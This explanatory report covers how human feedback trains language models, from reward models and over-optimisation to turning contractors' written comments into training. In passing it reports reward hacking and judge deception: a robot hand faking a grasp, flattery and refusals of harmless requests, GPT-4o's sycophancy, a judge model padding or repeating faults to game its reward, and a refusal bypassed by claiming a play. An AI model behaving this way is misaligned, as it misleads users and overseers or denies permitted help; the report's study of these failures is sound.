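# Human feedback on AI models that use natural language, and the contractors who give it

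## What is human feedback, and how does a model learn from it?

Human feedback is information from people about how an AI model should answer. It can be a choice between two answers, a score, a correction, a written comment, or an example to copy. Developers use it to train and test models. Much of it comes from contractors, who produce or judge this material. They are paid by the hour or by the task and are not employees. They are also called annotators, raters or tutors. Data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit contractors and sell their work to AI developers.

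### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers split a vast collection of documents into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model estimates at each point how likely each token is to come next. After each estimate, a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token according to its estimates, adds it to the text and repeats.

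Developers call the model at this stage a base model. It continues text whether or not the result is useful. Lambert gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026). Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

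The base model had continued the text as a web page might, which is what its training rewarded. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced the InstructGPT model, points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making a model larger does not by itself make it better at following those instructions.

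Post-training is the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text, to make it useful and well behaved. Developers combine several methods. They train the model to imitate good answers, which teaches it to respond to a question at all. They train it on people's preferences, which shapes tone, format and the many qualities that are hard to write down as rules. They also train it on problems whose answers a program can check. The gains can be large. According to Lambert, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average test score of a small open model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training and leaving most of the earlier training as it was.

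### The forms of feedback

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a model whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, and the model replies that a few tablets will do no harm. A pharmacist working as a contractor knows that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. She could share this with the developer in any of these forms.

| Form | Definition | What the pharmacist supplies |
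|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An ideal answer that a person writes for the model to imitate | A complete reply that warns against the combination, explains the bleeding risk and suggests asking a doctor about another painkiller |
| Comparison | A person's choice of the better of two or more outputs | She reads two replies and picks the one with the warning |
| Rating | A mark for one output on a fixed scale | 1 out of 5 |
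| Edit | A correction made directly in the output | She strikes out "will do no harm" and writes "can cause serious bleeding" |
| Language feedback | A written comment on what is wrong or right, and why | "This overlooks the bleeding risk with warfarin and should send the patient to a doctor or pharmacist." |
| Rubric | A list of weighted criteria for scoring answers | Warns of bleeding: 5 points. Suggests asking a professional: 3 points. Tells the patient to stop warfarin without advice: minus 5 points |

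These forms differ in how much detail they carry and how easily a person can produce them. A rating is simple to use in training, but *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, points out that reducing a complex answer to one number is a hard and ill-defined task. As a result, ratings vary from person to person and distinguish poorly between answers of similar quality. Rankings tend to be easier to collect, but neither form carries much detail. A 1 out of 5 doesn't show whether the pharmacist objected to the medicine or to the spelling. Her comment does, but training on comments takes extra steps because they aren't numbers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), for instance, a model rewrote its answers using people's comments, and the researchers then trained it on the best rewrites.

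Comparisons became the usual data for training on preferences. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), another textbook, describes pairwise comparison as one of the simplest and most common forms. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", or on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out a tie. They often reduce this rating to a simple choice between the two answers before training on it.

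A comparison only ranks the model's replies against each other. If both replies fail to account for the warfarin, the pharmacist may still pick one, perhaps for its more cautious tone, and the data will then record a wrong answer as the better reply.

### The reward model

The standard way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. InstructGPT set the pattern that textbooks still teach, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes it in three steps.

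1. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. They wrote demonstrations, and the company trained its model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text that a user gives a model).
2. For a set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a model that predicts how highly a person would rate an output.
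3. The model then wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that came with no human judgements at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm changed the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The last step requires a score for every answer the model tries, far more than 40 people could provide, so a reward model does the scoring. The reward model is usually a language model. Developers replace its final layer so that, given a prompt and an answer, it produces a single number instead of probabilities for the next token.

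That number has no natural unit. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, gives it a meaning by tying scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the reply with the bleeding warning scores 2.0 and the reply without it scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the predicted chance that people choose the reply with the warning is 1 divided by 1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 73%, because only the gap matters. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point by hand, and it shifted the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

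Training uses the formula in reverse to infer scores from people's choices, because nobody supplies the scores directly. Suppose 100 people compare the two replies and 73 choose the warning. A gap of 0 between the scores would predict 50 such choices, and a gap of 3 would predict 95. A gap of about 1 makes the actual result most probable.

Real data seldom contain 100 judgements of one pair, so the reward model has to learn from thousands of different pairs. For each recorded choice, the training program calculates the probability that the current scores gave to the chosen answer, then adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise that probability. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the scores gave the warning a 73% probability and the person chose it, the error is 0.31. If the person chose the other reply, the error is 1.31, and the parameters change more because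 the choice was less expected. Over many choices, features that recur in the chosen answers come to raise the score, even for answers that nobody has judged. These features may include a clear warning or mere length.

The formula assumes that all answers sit on one scale. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, it implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. Actual preferences may not follow this pattern. For example, a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. Lambert treats the formula only as a useful approximation. As an indication of how close it comes, InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose judgements were used to train them, and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. Members of the first group agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so much of the models'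 error may come from disagreement among people.

The developer can then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less probable. After many rounds, replies like the one to the patient normally include a warning about bleeding, which was once rare. Imitating a demonstration pulls the model towards one text, token by token, whereas RLHF works on whole answers and also supplies examples of what to avoid. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the cycle.

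### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates the judgment of the people whose choices it predicts, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Over-optimisation is training a language model so hard against a reward model that the scores keep rising while real quality falls. For example, if contractors happened to choose longer answers somewhat more often, the language model can raise its score by padding its answers. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model scores higher on new prompts too, but its answers are worse because the score doesn't fully measure quality.

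Lambert lists the symptoms familiar from early chat models: stock phrases such as "Certainly!", needless apology, flattery, refusals of harmless requests, and long, confident answers that help no more than short ones. He also describes an experiment that Anthropic published in 2022. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. At first, its scores from both reward models rose. By about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used in training no longer carried over to the other. The same problem appears to have affected a product in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it extremely flattering. It told a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Preference data that give more weight to support than to accuracy can reinforce such behaviour.

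The usual defence is a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For each answer, the training program uses

reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_old is the probability that the earlier model gave to it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose an answer has become 20 times more probable than it was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points, and it has to score that much better to be worth the drift. Strange answers that the earlier model would almost never have written become expensive. The penalty slows over-optimisation without curing it, and in Lambert's view nothing can cure it entirely as long as the score comes from a learned model.

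### Training and evaluation

Because a rising score proves little by itself, developers also need feedback that they use only to evaluate the model, not to train it. The pharmacist's comparison could go into the reward model's data, or it could help show whether this month's version answers patients better than last month's. Developers should not use it for both, because a model trained on her judgement may do well on that question without having improved on any other.

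OpenAI kept training and evaluation separate by testing InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose prompts it had not used in training. It also hired a separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, to judge the answers. It told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, the company's earlier model, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The separate group had similar preferences, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. However, none of the contractors were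 the customers who had sent the prompts, so they had to guess what those customers wanted.

### Tasks that a program can check

Some tasks need no reward model. If a user asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a program can compare the model's answer with 77. If a user asks for code, a program can run it and check whether it passes tests. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method produced the "reasoning" models that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

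Someone has to judge whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, complete and pitched at the right level. A program can check whether the reply about warfarin contains the word "bleeding", but not whether a worried patient would understand what to do next. A rubric allows more of the checking to be automated by breaking the expert's judgement into smaller questions that a grader model (a language model that scores another model's output) can answer.

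Even when a task can be checked with tests, the tests can miss flaws. Lambert illustrates the method with a short function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the series in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The function passes all three of its tests and earns full reward. However, it recalculates the same values so many times that it would become impractically slow on a large input. A programmer reading the code would notice this problem, but none of the tests checks for it.

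AI models have taken over part of the judging and much of the writing. According to Lambert, models now write most demonstrations, except for some of the hardest problems. Academic studies find that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones, but the leading developers still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. People also still provide the reference answers for most tests and judge work at the edge of what models can do.

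## Why is an expert's feedback worth more when the model can talk?

Researchers trained AI systems on human comparisons before those systems could write useful text. The early experiments used simulated robots and video games, where specialists knew little more than ordinary contractors. With text, people could judge a wider range of tasks and explain their judgements.

### Choosing between video clips

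In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems on goals that are hard to write as a formula. They used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the score from the learning system. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the system's behaviour and picked the clip in which "better things happen". They could also call a tie or click "can't tell". The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and trained the system on the reward model's scores while contractors kept comparing new clips.

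People took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each game used 5,500, or between 30 minutes and five hours of work per task. The researchers estimated that five hours at the US minimum wage would cost about $36. On the robot tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true score. Results on the games were more mixed.

Contractors could learn most of what the job required from a page of instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to prefer movement to the right and to break ties by height. For the games, they played for five minutes before giving feedback. DeepMind (2017) presented these modest demands as a strength, noting that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough.

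In the same experiment, a perfect judge's choice was usually worth no more than two of a contractor's. Christiano and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On most robot tasks, a contractor's comparison was worth at least half as much as the program's. On many of the games, 5,500 human choices did about as well as 3,300 from the program. The clearest exception was the game Q*bert, where the program's choices eventually produced good play but the system trained on human choices never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

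The researchers also taught Hopper to do backflips, for which no score existed. They judged the clips themselves, making 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, mentions that writing a formula for the backflip took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. A gymnastics coach might have noticed a weak take-off or a late tuck, but could only have pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better clip.

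The post also describes a robot hand that was meant to grasp objects. It fooled the people judging the video by moving between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. A robotics engineer who suspected the trick could not have asked the model whether its fingers were touching the object. The engineer could only have preferred the other clip, which would not have helped if both clips showed the same trick.

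### The argument from language

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text instead of clips. They believed that learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe for real-world tasks. They were not arguing for hiring specialists, but combined with later claims by other researchers, their view forms a five-step argument for expert feedback.

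A model that can talk can be given tasks on which expertise matters. Ziegler and colleagues expected that the complex goals people need to specify in the real world would usually involve language, and often require it. Their own tasks were simple ones, such as summarising articles and continuing stories in a cheerful or vivid style. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the harder example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law.

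A judge who lacks expert knowledge can make the model worse. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI (the work of making AI systems do what people want), explained how in a 2023 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. People reward answers they think are true, so when they are mistaken, they train the model to make things up. They may also train it to withhold correct information that they don't know. Leike said he could not reliably reward a model for its knowledge of biology because he knew too little biology.

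The expert can read the output. Pharmacists, lawyers and editors already judge text as part of their work, and judging usually takes less time than writing. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) gives the example of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where a paper may take more than 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the reviews are informative, but less so than the 77% suggests. Leike also gives examples where judging is hard, such as telling good nutritional supplements from bad ones, which shoppers can't do without laboratory equipment.

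These two steps make an expert's comparison more valuable, even without a comment. When the pharmacist picks the reply that warns about warfarin, she uses her training, although the data record only "A" or "B".

An expert can question the model, and it can give reasons. Ziegler and colleagues thought language was particularly important when a system has to communicate back to a person to get more accurate feedback. The pharmacist can ask why a few tablets of ibuprofen would do no harm, and the reply may show that the model didn't account for the warfarin. Irving and Askell discuss a more elaborate version called debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In their example, one model suggests a holiday in Bali. The other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.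 The judge can then weigh the passport problem without having had to think of it.

The expert can give reasons as well as a choice. Irving and Askell suspected that people answer less accurately when asked "Do you prefer A or B?" than when asked which they prefer in light of a particular argument. The bare question tends to prompt a quick intuition, but the researchers also want slower deliberation. A written reason also shows what the expert objected to, which a choice alone does not.

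A trained language model already has concepts it can use to interpret those reasons. Leike recalled in 2022 that, a few years earlier, advanced AI had seemed likely to come from systems trained from scratch in games. Developers would have had to teach those systems about human society and what people care about. Language models, he wrote, come "preloaded" with much of humanity's knowledge, including about human preferences and values. He told 80,000 Hours that being able to talk to them and express one's views made many things easier. Hopper needed 900 comparisons because it started with no concept of a backflip. A language model was trained on many descriptions of warfarin and bleeding, so one sentence may be enough to point out that its reply left them out.

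Each step can hold or fail without the others. For example, InstructGPT's success with rankings is little evidence that models can use written reasons well.

### How much information a judgement carries

Information theory gives a rough way to compare these kinds of feedback. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Feedback that picks out one of N equally likely possibilities carries log₂(N) bits.

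| Feedback | Possibilities | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two answers | 2 | 1 |
| The best of four answers | 4 | 2 |
| A comment naming one of 16 faults | 16 | 4 |
| A full ranking of four answers, without ties | 24 | 4.6 |
| A comment naming one of 16 faults and the one of eight sentences that contains it | 128 | 7 |

The figures are upper limits because real possibilities are rarely equally likely. If the developer can already predict with 90% confidence which answer the pharmacist will choose, that choice carries only 0.47 bits on average.

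Mistakes reduce the figure further, and here expertise makes a large difference even to a simple comparison. Suppose that either of two answers is equally likely to be the better one, and that a judge picks correctly with probability p. Each choice then carries

1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits about which answer is better. A judge who is right 75% of the time supplies 0.19 bits, and one who is right 95% of the time supplies 0.71, nearly four times as much. A judge who can only guess supplies none. Averaging many non-experts helps if they make different mistakes. If they all believe that ibuprofen is harmless, a hundred of them will record the same wrong choice.

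A comment can carry more information than a comparison, but only if the model interprets it correctly. Suppose each comment names one of 16 faults, and the model identifies the right one half the time and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random. The information that gets through falls from 4 bits to about 1, about the same as a perfect comparison would give. If the developer trains on every interpretation as though it were correct, half the corrections will address a fault that the expert never mentioned. Bits also measure how many possibilities the feedback rules out, not how much they matter, so a comment about a misspelt drug name may carry as many bits as one about a dangerous dose.

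The value of a comment also depends on how long it takes to write. Contractors who spend three to five seconds on each pair of clips can make 12 to 20 comparisons a minute, each giving at most 1 bit. A 4-bit comment that takes a minute to write compares badly with that. But with long written answers, people spend most of their time reading. Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four texts instead of two, partly so that each person had to read and understand the prompt only once for all four. If the pharmacist has spent five minutes reading two replies, one more minute on a comment could raise her contribution from 1 bit to as many as 5.

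### Teaching in words

Experiments with simple tasks show what people say when they can teach freely. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) paired 208 people as teachers and learners in an online game. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot to collect coloured shapes, some of which added points and some of which subtracted them. Only the teacher could see the shapes' values. After each round, the teacher could send the learner any message.

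Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds ("Not a good move"). They described what was valuable in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad") and said what the learner should have done in only 6% ("Top left would have been better"). Some rounds contained more than one kind of feedback. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

Sumers and colleagues then built programs that could learn from such messages. One scored each message by how positive or negative it was, identified the features it referred to, and used regression to estimate the value of each colour and shape. "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16, and the program applied that score only to yellow. Praise applied to everything the robot had just collected, so a bad object collected with several good ones could also get credit. All of the programs learned when human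 teachers returned to train them. The best did nearly as well as human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

In a later study, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), compared instructions with descriptions. They imagined a guide advising a tourist who is picking mushrooms. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, such as the spotted red one. A description gives the value of a feature, for example that being blue is worth −2. The guide knows which mushrooms grow in the tourist's first patch, but not what will grow in later ones. If the tourist will make H choices, the value of a message is

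(1/H) × its value in the first patch + (1 − 1/H) × its expected value in an unknown patch

Only the first patch counts when H is 1, but when H is 4, three-quarters of the weight falls on patches the guide can't see. In simulations, instructions did best for a single choice, because the guide could name the best mushroom in view. But an instruction to pick the spotted red mushroom is useless in a patch without one, whereas a warning about blue mushrooms applies wherever they grow. Descriptions therefore did better once the tourist had to make enough choices alone.

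People followed much the same pattern. When 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, they mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those going on to others. However, the participants chose their messages from menus, and in the model, guide and tourist agreed on what every word meant.

If the finding carries over to chat models, contractors may help more people by stating the general fact behind a correction. A contractor comments once, and the model then answers many people without her. For example, "Tell this patient to avoid ibuprofen" corrects one reply, while "Ibuprofen and similar painkillers raise the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners" also helps the next patient, who asks about naproxen.

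More recently, *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) tested written comments against comparisons. Its 26 participants had to guide a program through a grid with furniture in it, along a ten-step path that they could see but it could not. Some chose the better of two attempts. Others wrote comments on a single attempt, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turned these into labels for good and bad squares.

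Many early comments were useless to the model. One participant told it to follow the grey path to the star, but the model had no access to the position of either and had to learn both. In two short paragraphs of guidance, the researchers then asked people not to mention the path or compare attempts, and to describe places by their position relative to the furniture. One participant then wrote, "Go above the clock and then through the toilet."

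After four rounds, the program had found the exact path in 25.5% of runs with guided comments, but never with unguided comments or comparisons. Four comparisons carry at most 4 bits, enough to tell apart 16 paths, and the grid allowed far more, so their failure is not very surprising. The number of wrong steps is a fairer measure. Guided comments cut it to about a third of its original level, significantly lower than comparisons did, while unguided comments did roughly as well as comparisons. Much of the advantage of language therefore depended on telling people what the model could understand.

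Martín-Urcelay and colleagues reduced the error by a further 23% by replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.5, which required no extra work from the participants. Even so, only 70.6% of the labels derived from guided comments were correct, against 63.7% for comparisons.

In another test, a program had to make an orange X on one face of a Rubik's cube. When trained on the true score, it got stuck with three of the five squares correct, but after ten comments it completed the pattern. One useful comment was that the top right corner should be orange, not red. Someone comparing results can only choose between things the program has already done, but someone writing a comment can describe something it has never tried. In the same way, the pharmacist can write a warning that is missing from both of a chat model's replies.

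These experiments used small tasks with known answers. None measured what happens when specialists comment on long professional texts, where it is harder to tell whether the model understood the comments.

### Objections to the argument

Fluent text can hide errors, much as the robot hand hid the object. Irving and Askell warned that advanced systems might give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to notice. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because a system trained on human judgements may have no standard of truth apart from what people call the best answer. Ziegler and colleagues already suspected that their summarising models exploited simple rules of thumb used by contractors. Leike told 80,000 Hours that people want a model to learn not to write bugs, but their feedback fits equally well with the model learning to avoid only the bugs that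 people find.

An expert's feedback is more valuable because she finds more of the bugs, but she won't find them all. Leike proposed giving evaluators help from AI, since checking a bug that a model has flagged is easier than searching for every bug unaided. He reported in 2022 that people who saw a model's criticisms of written summaries found 50% more flaws than people working alone. This help still depends on the model flagging the important flaws.

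A second difficulty is that the reasons people give for a choice may not be why they made it. Irving and Askell proposed asking people about specific cases partly because people may not be able to reliably report the reasoning behind their intuitions, which is an argument for comparisons over comments. The pharmacist might prefer a reply for its cautious tone and then mention the bleeding risk because it seems a more professional reason. Her comment would still be true, and a model could learn something from it, but it would not explain her choice. Collecting both kinds of feedback is a partial check. If the model revises its reply as she asked and she still prefers the old one, her comment did not fully explain her preference.

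A model's explanations can also be incomplete. OpenAI tested this by training a model to detect flawed answers, then comparing the flaws it could detect with those it named when asked for criticism. Leike wrote in 2022 that the gap was surprisingly small, although it didn't shrink as models grew larger. This is some evidence that models of the time would name the flaws they could detect, but it doesn't show that a model's explanation of its own answer describes how it reached that answer.

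Finally, people and models can use the same word for different concepts. Irving and Askell cite a study of commercial programs that classify people by gender. Several had error rates of 1% for white men but failed on up to 34% of black women. A rule that mentions gender would therefore not apply in the way its author intended. Leike told 80,000 Hours that, in principle, a language model need not use very human-like concepts, though he expected to find them somewhere in the model because they are useful. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed to models that refused to help with crimes until the user said that the request was for a play, so what they had learned about crime wasn't quite what their developers meant.

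An expert can respond by testing her comment on new cases. If the pharmacist has told the model to warn about bleeding, she can ask about another painkiller, another blood thinner and a patient who takes neither. The answers will show whether the model has learned the general point or only added a sentence about warfarin, but not whether it will act on that point when nobody is checking. Wiblin also raised the worry that a model might know exactly what people want without sharing the goal. Leike agreed that this problem was central. He called understanding an important first step and said his team was still trying to work out how to get models to care.

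## How is a written comment turned into training?

A written comment can't be used directly in training, which needs either a text for the model to imitate or a score for it to raise. A model trained to imitate the pharmacist's comment about warfarin would learn to reply to patients by criticising an answer they had never seen. Reducing her comment to a score would lose what she said about bleeding.

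Researchers have had a language model use the comment to rewrite the faulty answer, then trained on the rewrite. They have also trained reward models to detect the faults that people notice, and used new comments to correct a reward model partway through training. All these methods rely on a language model to interpret the comment, so the model's misreadings end up in the training.

### Training on rewritten answers

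*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) proposed the basic method. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) developed it into a repeating cycle called imitation learning from language feedback.

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. A person comments on the draft.
3. A model reads the question, the draft and the comment, and writes several revisions.
4. The researchers use a program to select the revision that follows the comment best.
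5. They train the model to produce that revision from the question alone.
6. The improved model writes new drafts, and the cycle starts again.

A model uses the comment to write the revision, but the fifth step leaves the comment out of the training example. The example contains only the patient's question and the finished reply, because future patients won't supply a comment.

Both papers tested the method by having OpenAI's GPT-3 summarise texts. The 2022 paper reported summaries of roughly human quality after only 100 samples of human feedback. The 2023 paper attributed that quality to combining comments with comparisons, so comments alone may not have been enough.

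The method also requires a model that can follow the comment. In a controlled test where models had to remove words from a text, only those with 175 billion parameters followed the feedback accurately. This was a limit of models at the time, and by 2025 researchers were training models less than half that size to revise long answers.

In a 2023 experiment, the model learned more from its own rewrites than from summaries written by people, even though the people's summaries were better. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* suggests that the model could imitate the rewrites more closely. This may be because a person's summary differs from the model's draft in vocabulary and order as well as substance, and training teaches the model all of these differences, while a rewrite may change little beyond what the comment mentioned.

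In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained one model to comment on answers and another to rewrite them. More than 7,000 contractors supplied the data, which included comments on about 82,000 answers and edited versions of about 14,000. Here the feedback model does imitate the contractors' comments, because its only job is to write comments. The edit model imitates their edits. When a user asks a question, one model drafts a reply, the feedback model comments on it and the edit model rewrites it.

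The edit model learned through imitation to copy drafts, and it left about 30% of them entirely unchanged even when the comments described clear faults. A contractor who corrects one sentence leaves most of the text alone, so a model that copies the whole draft still predicts most of the tokens correctly. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to unchanged drafts and to edits that didn't address the comments. After reinforcement learning against this reward model, the edit model stopped copying drafts.

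On Arena Hard, an automatically scored test of difficult requests, the comments and edits raised the score of NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from 85.0 to 87.0 and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. To find out how much the comments contributed, the researchers trained another edit model on the same edits without the comments. The NVIDIA model scored 84.5 with this editor, slightly worse than with no editing, and 86.4 with the matching editor that read comments. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the editor without comments did better, by 67.4 to 64.4. Comments therefore seem to help mainly when the fault is hard to find, although each Arena Hard score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

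The researchers then generated eight drafts for each request and 16 useful comments for each draft, and used a reward model to pick the best result. This brought the score to 91.0, and a newer selection model raised it to 92.7, just above DeepSeek R1's 92.3. The process took about 16 times as much text as a single answer. In a small check, people compared 44 of the system's answers with the original model's and judged 16 better, 7 worse and 21 about the same.

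To avoid generating so much text for every user, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models to produce the finished rewrites directly. The cycle is much the same as before, except that a model writes the comments instead of a person. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but the original drafts came from the Nemotron model, which already scored 85.0, so much of the gain must have come from imitating a stronger model. The Nemotron model's own rise, from 85.0 to 88.4, better indicates what the commenting, rewriting and selection added.

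### Training a judge on comments

Comments can also train the model that scores answers. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin et al., 2023) took an early step by using human judgements to train a model to evaluate answers.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba worked on generative reward models. Such a model writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one, instead of only producing a number. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human choice and 0 if it doesn't.

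With only two possible verdicts, the judge can often be right by luck. If it finds the real fault in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be guesses. Training will reinforce the critiques that came with those guesses as strongly as the sound ones. By contrast, a mathematics problem usually has many possible answers, so a model seldom reaches the right one through bad reasoning.

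In one example, the judge compared two explanations of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human commenter also chose the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors, such as attributing the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge earned full reward even though its critique missed these errors.

To see how common this was, the researchers compared the judges' critiques with comments that people had written on the same answers. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those from RM-R1, a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro made these comparisons, including those of its own critiques, so the figures are approximate.

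The researchers changed the reward so that the critique counted too.

1. People choose between two answers and explain their choice in writing.
2. The judge writes its own critique of the two answers and picks one.
3. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main points from both critiques and measures how far they overlap.
4. The judge receives −1 if its output has the wrong format, 0 if it picks the wrong answer and 1 if it picks the right one. It receives a bonus for a right choice if the overlap is above 0.5.
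5. Reinforcement learning trains the judge on these rewards.

The overlap is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's points that the person also made) with recall (the share of the person's points that the judge also made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the pharmacist objects that a reply omits the bleeding risk and doesn't suggest asking a professional. A judge whose output includes both points and a complaint about the tone has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score is 0.8, so it gets the bonus. A judge whose output includes four points, only one of which matches hers, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 score is 0.33, so it gets no bonus.

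The human comment makes this scoring much more reliable. The researchers labelled a small sample of 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels 49% of the time when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a person's.

The judge still exploited the reward. When the researchers scored recall alone, it listed an excessive number of faults so that some would match. When they used the F1 score, long training led it to repeat the same point many times. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition.

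Written comments are expensive, and only about 36,000 of the 164,000 pairs in the main training data had them. The researchers therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward that the judge's critique would have received if compared with a human comment. MetaRM reads the question, the two answers and the critique, and its predictions supply the bonus for pairs without comments. Because the judge's critiques change during training, the researchers updated MetaRM at every step. A version left unchanged gradually became less accurate.

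In one test, MetaRM had human comments for only half of the pairs and did about as well as using comments for all of them. Giving the bonus only where comments existed did worse than giving no bonus, perhaps because the judge then received different rewards for similar critiques.

Across seven tests, the 7-billion-parameter judge picked the better answer 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the same judge trained with rewards for verdicts alone. The paper gives the first judge's overall score as 64.8%, but this doesn't match the seven results it lists. The gain is therefore about 1.8 percentage points, rather than the 3.2 implied by the paper's overall score.

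The effect on a language model was larger. The researchers used each judge to train a separate copy of the same model, then had four AI models, but no people, compare the copies' answers. On average, the AI models preferred answers from the copy trained with the comment-based judge 52% of the time and answers from the other copy 39% of the time; the rest were ties. The preferred answers were also shorter, so padding doesn't explain the result.

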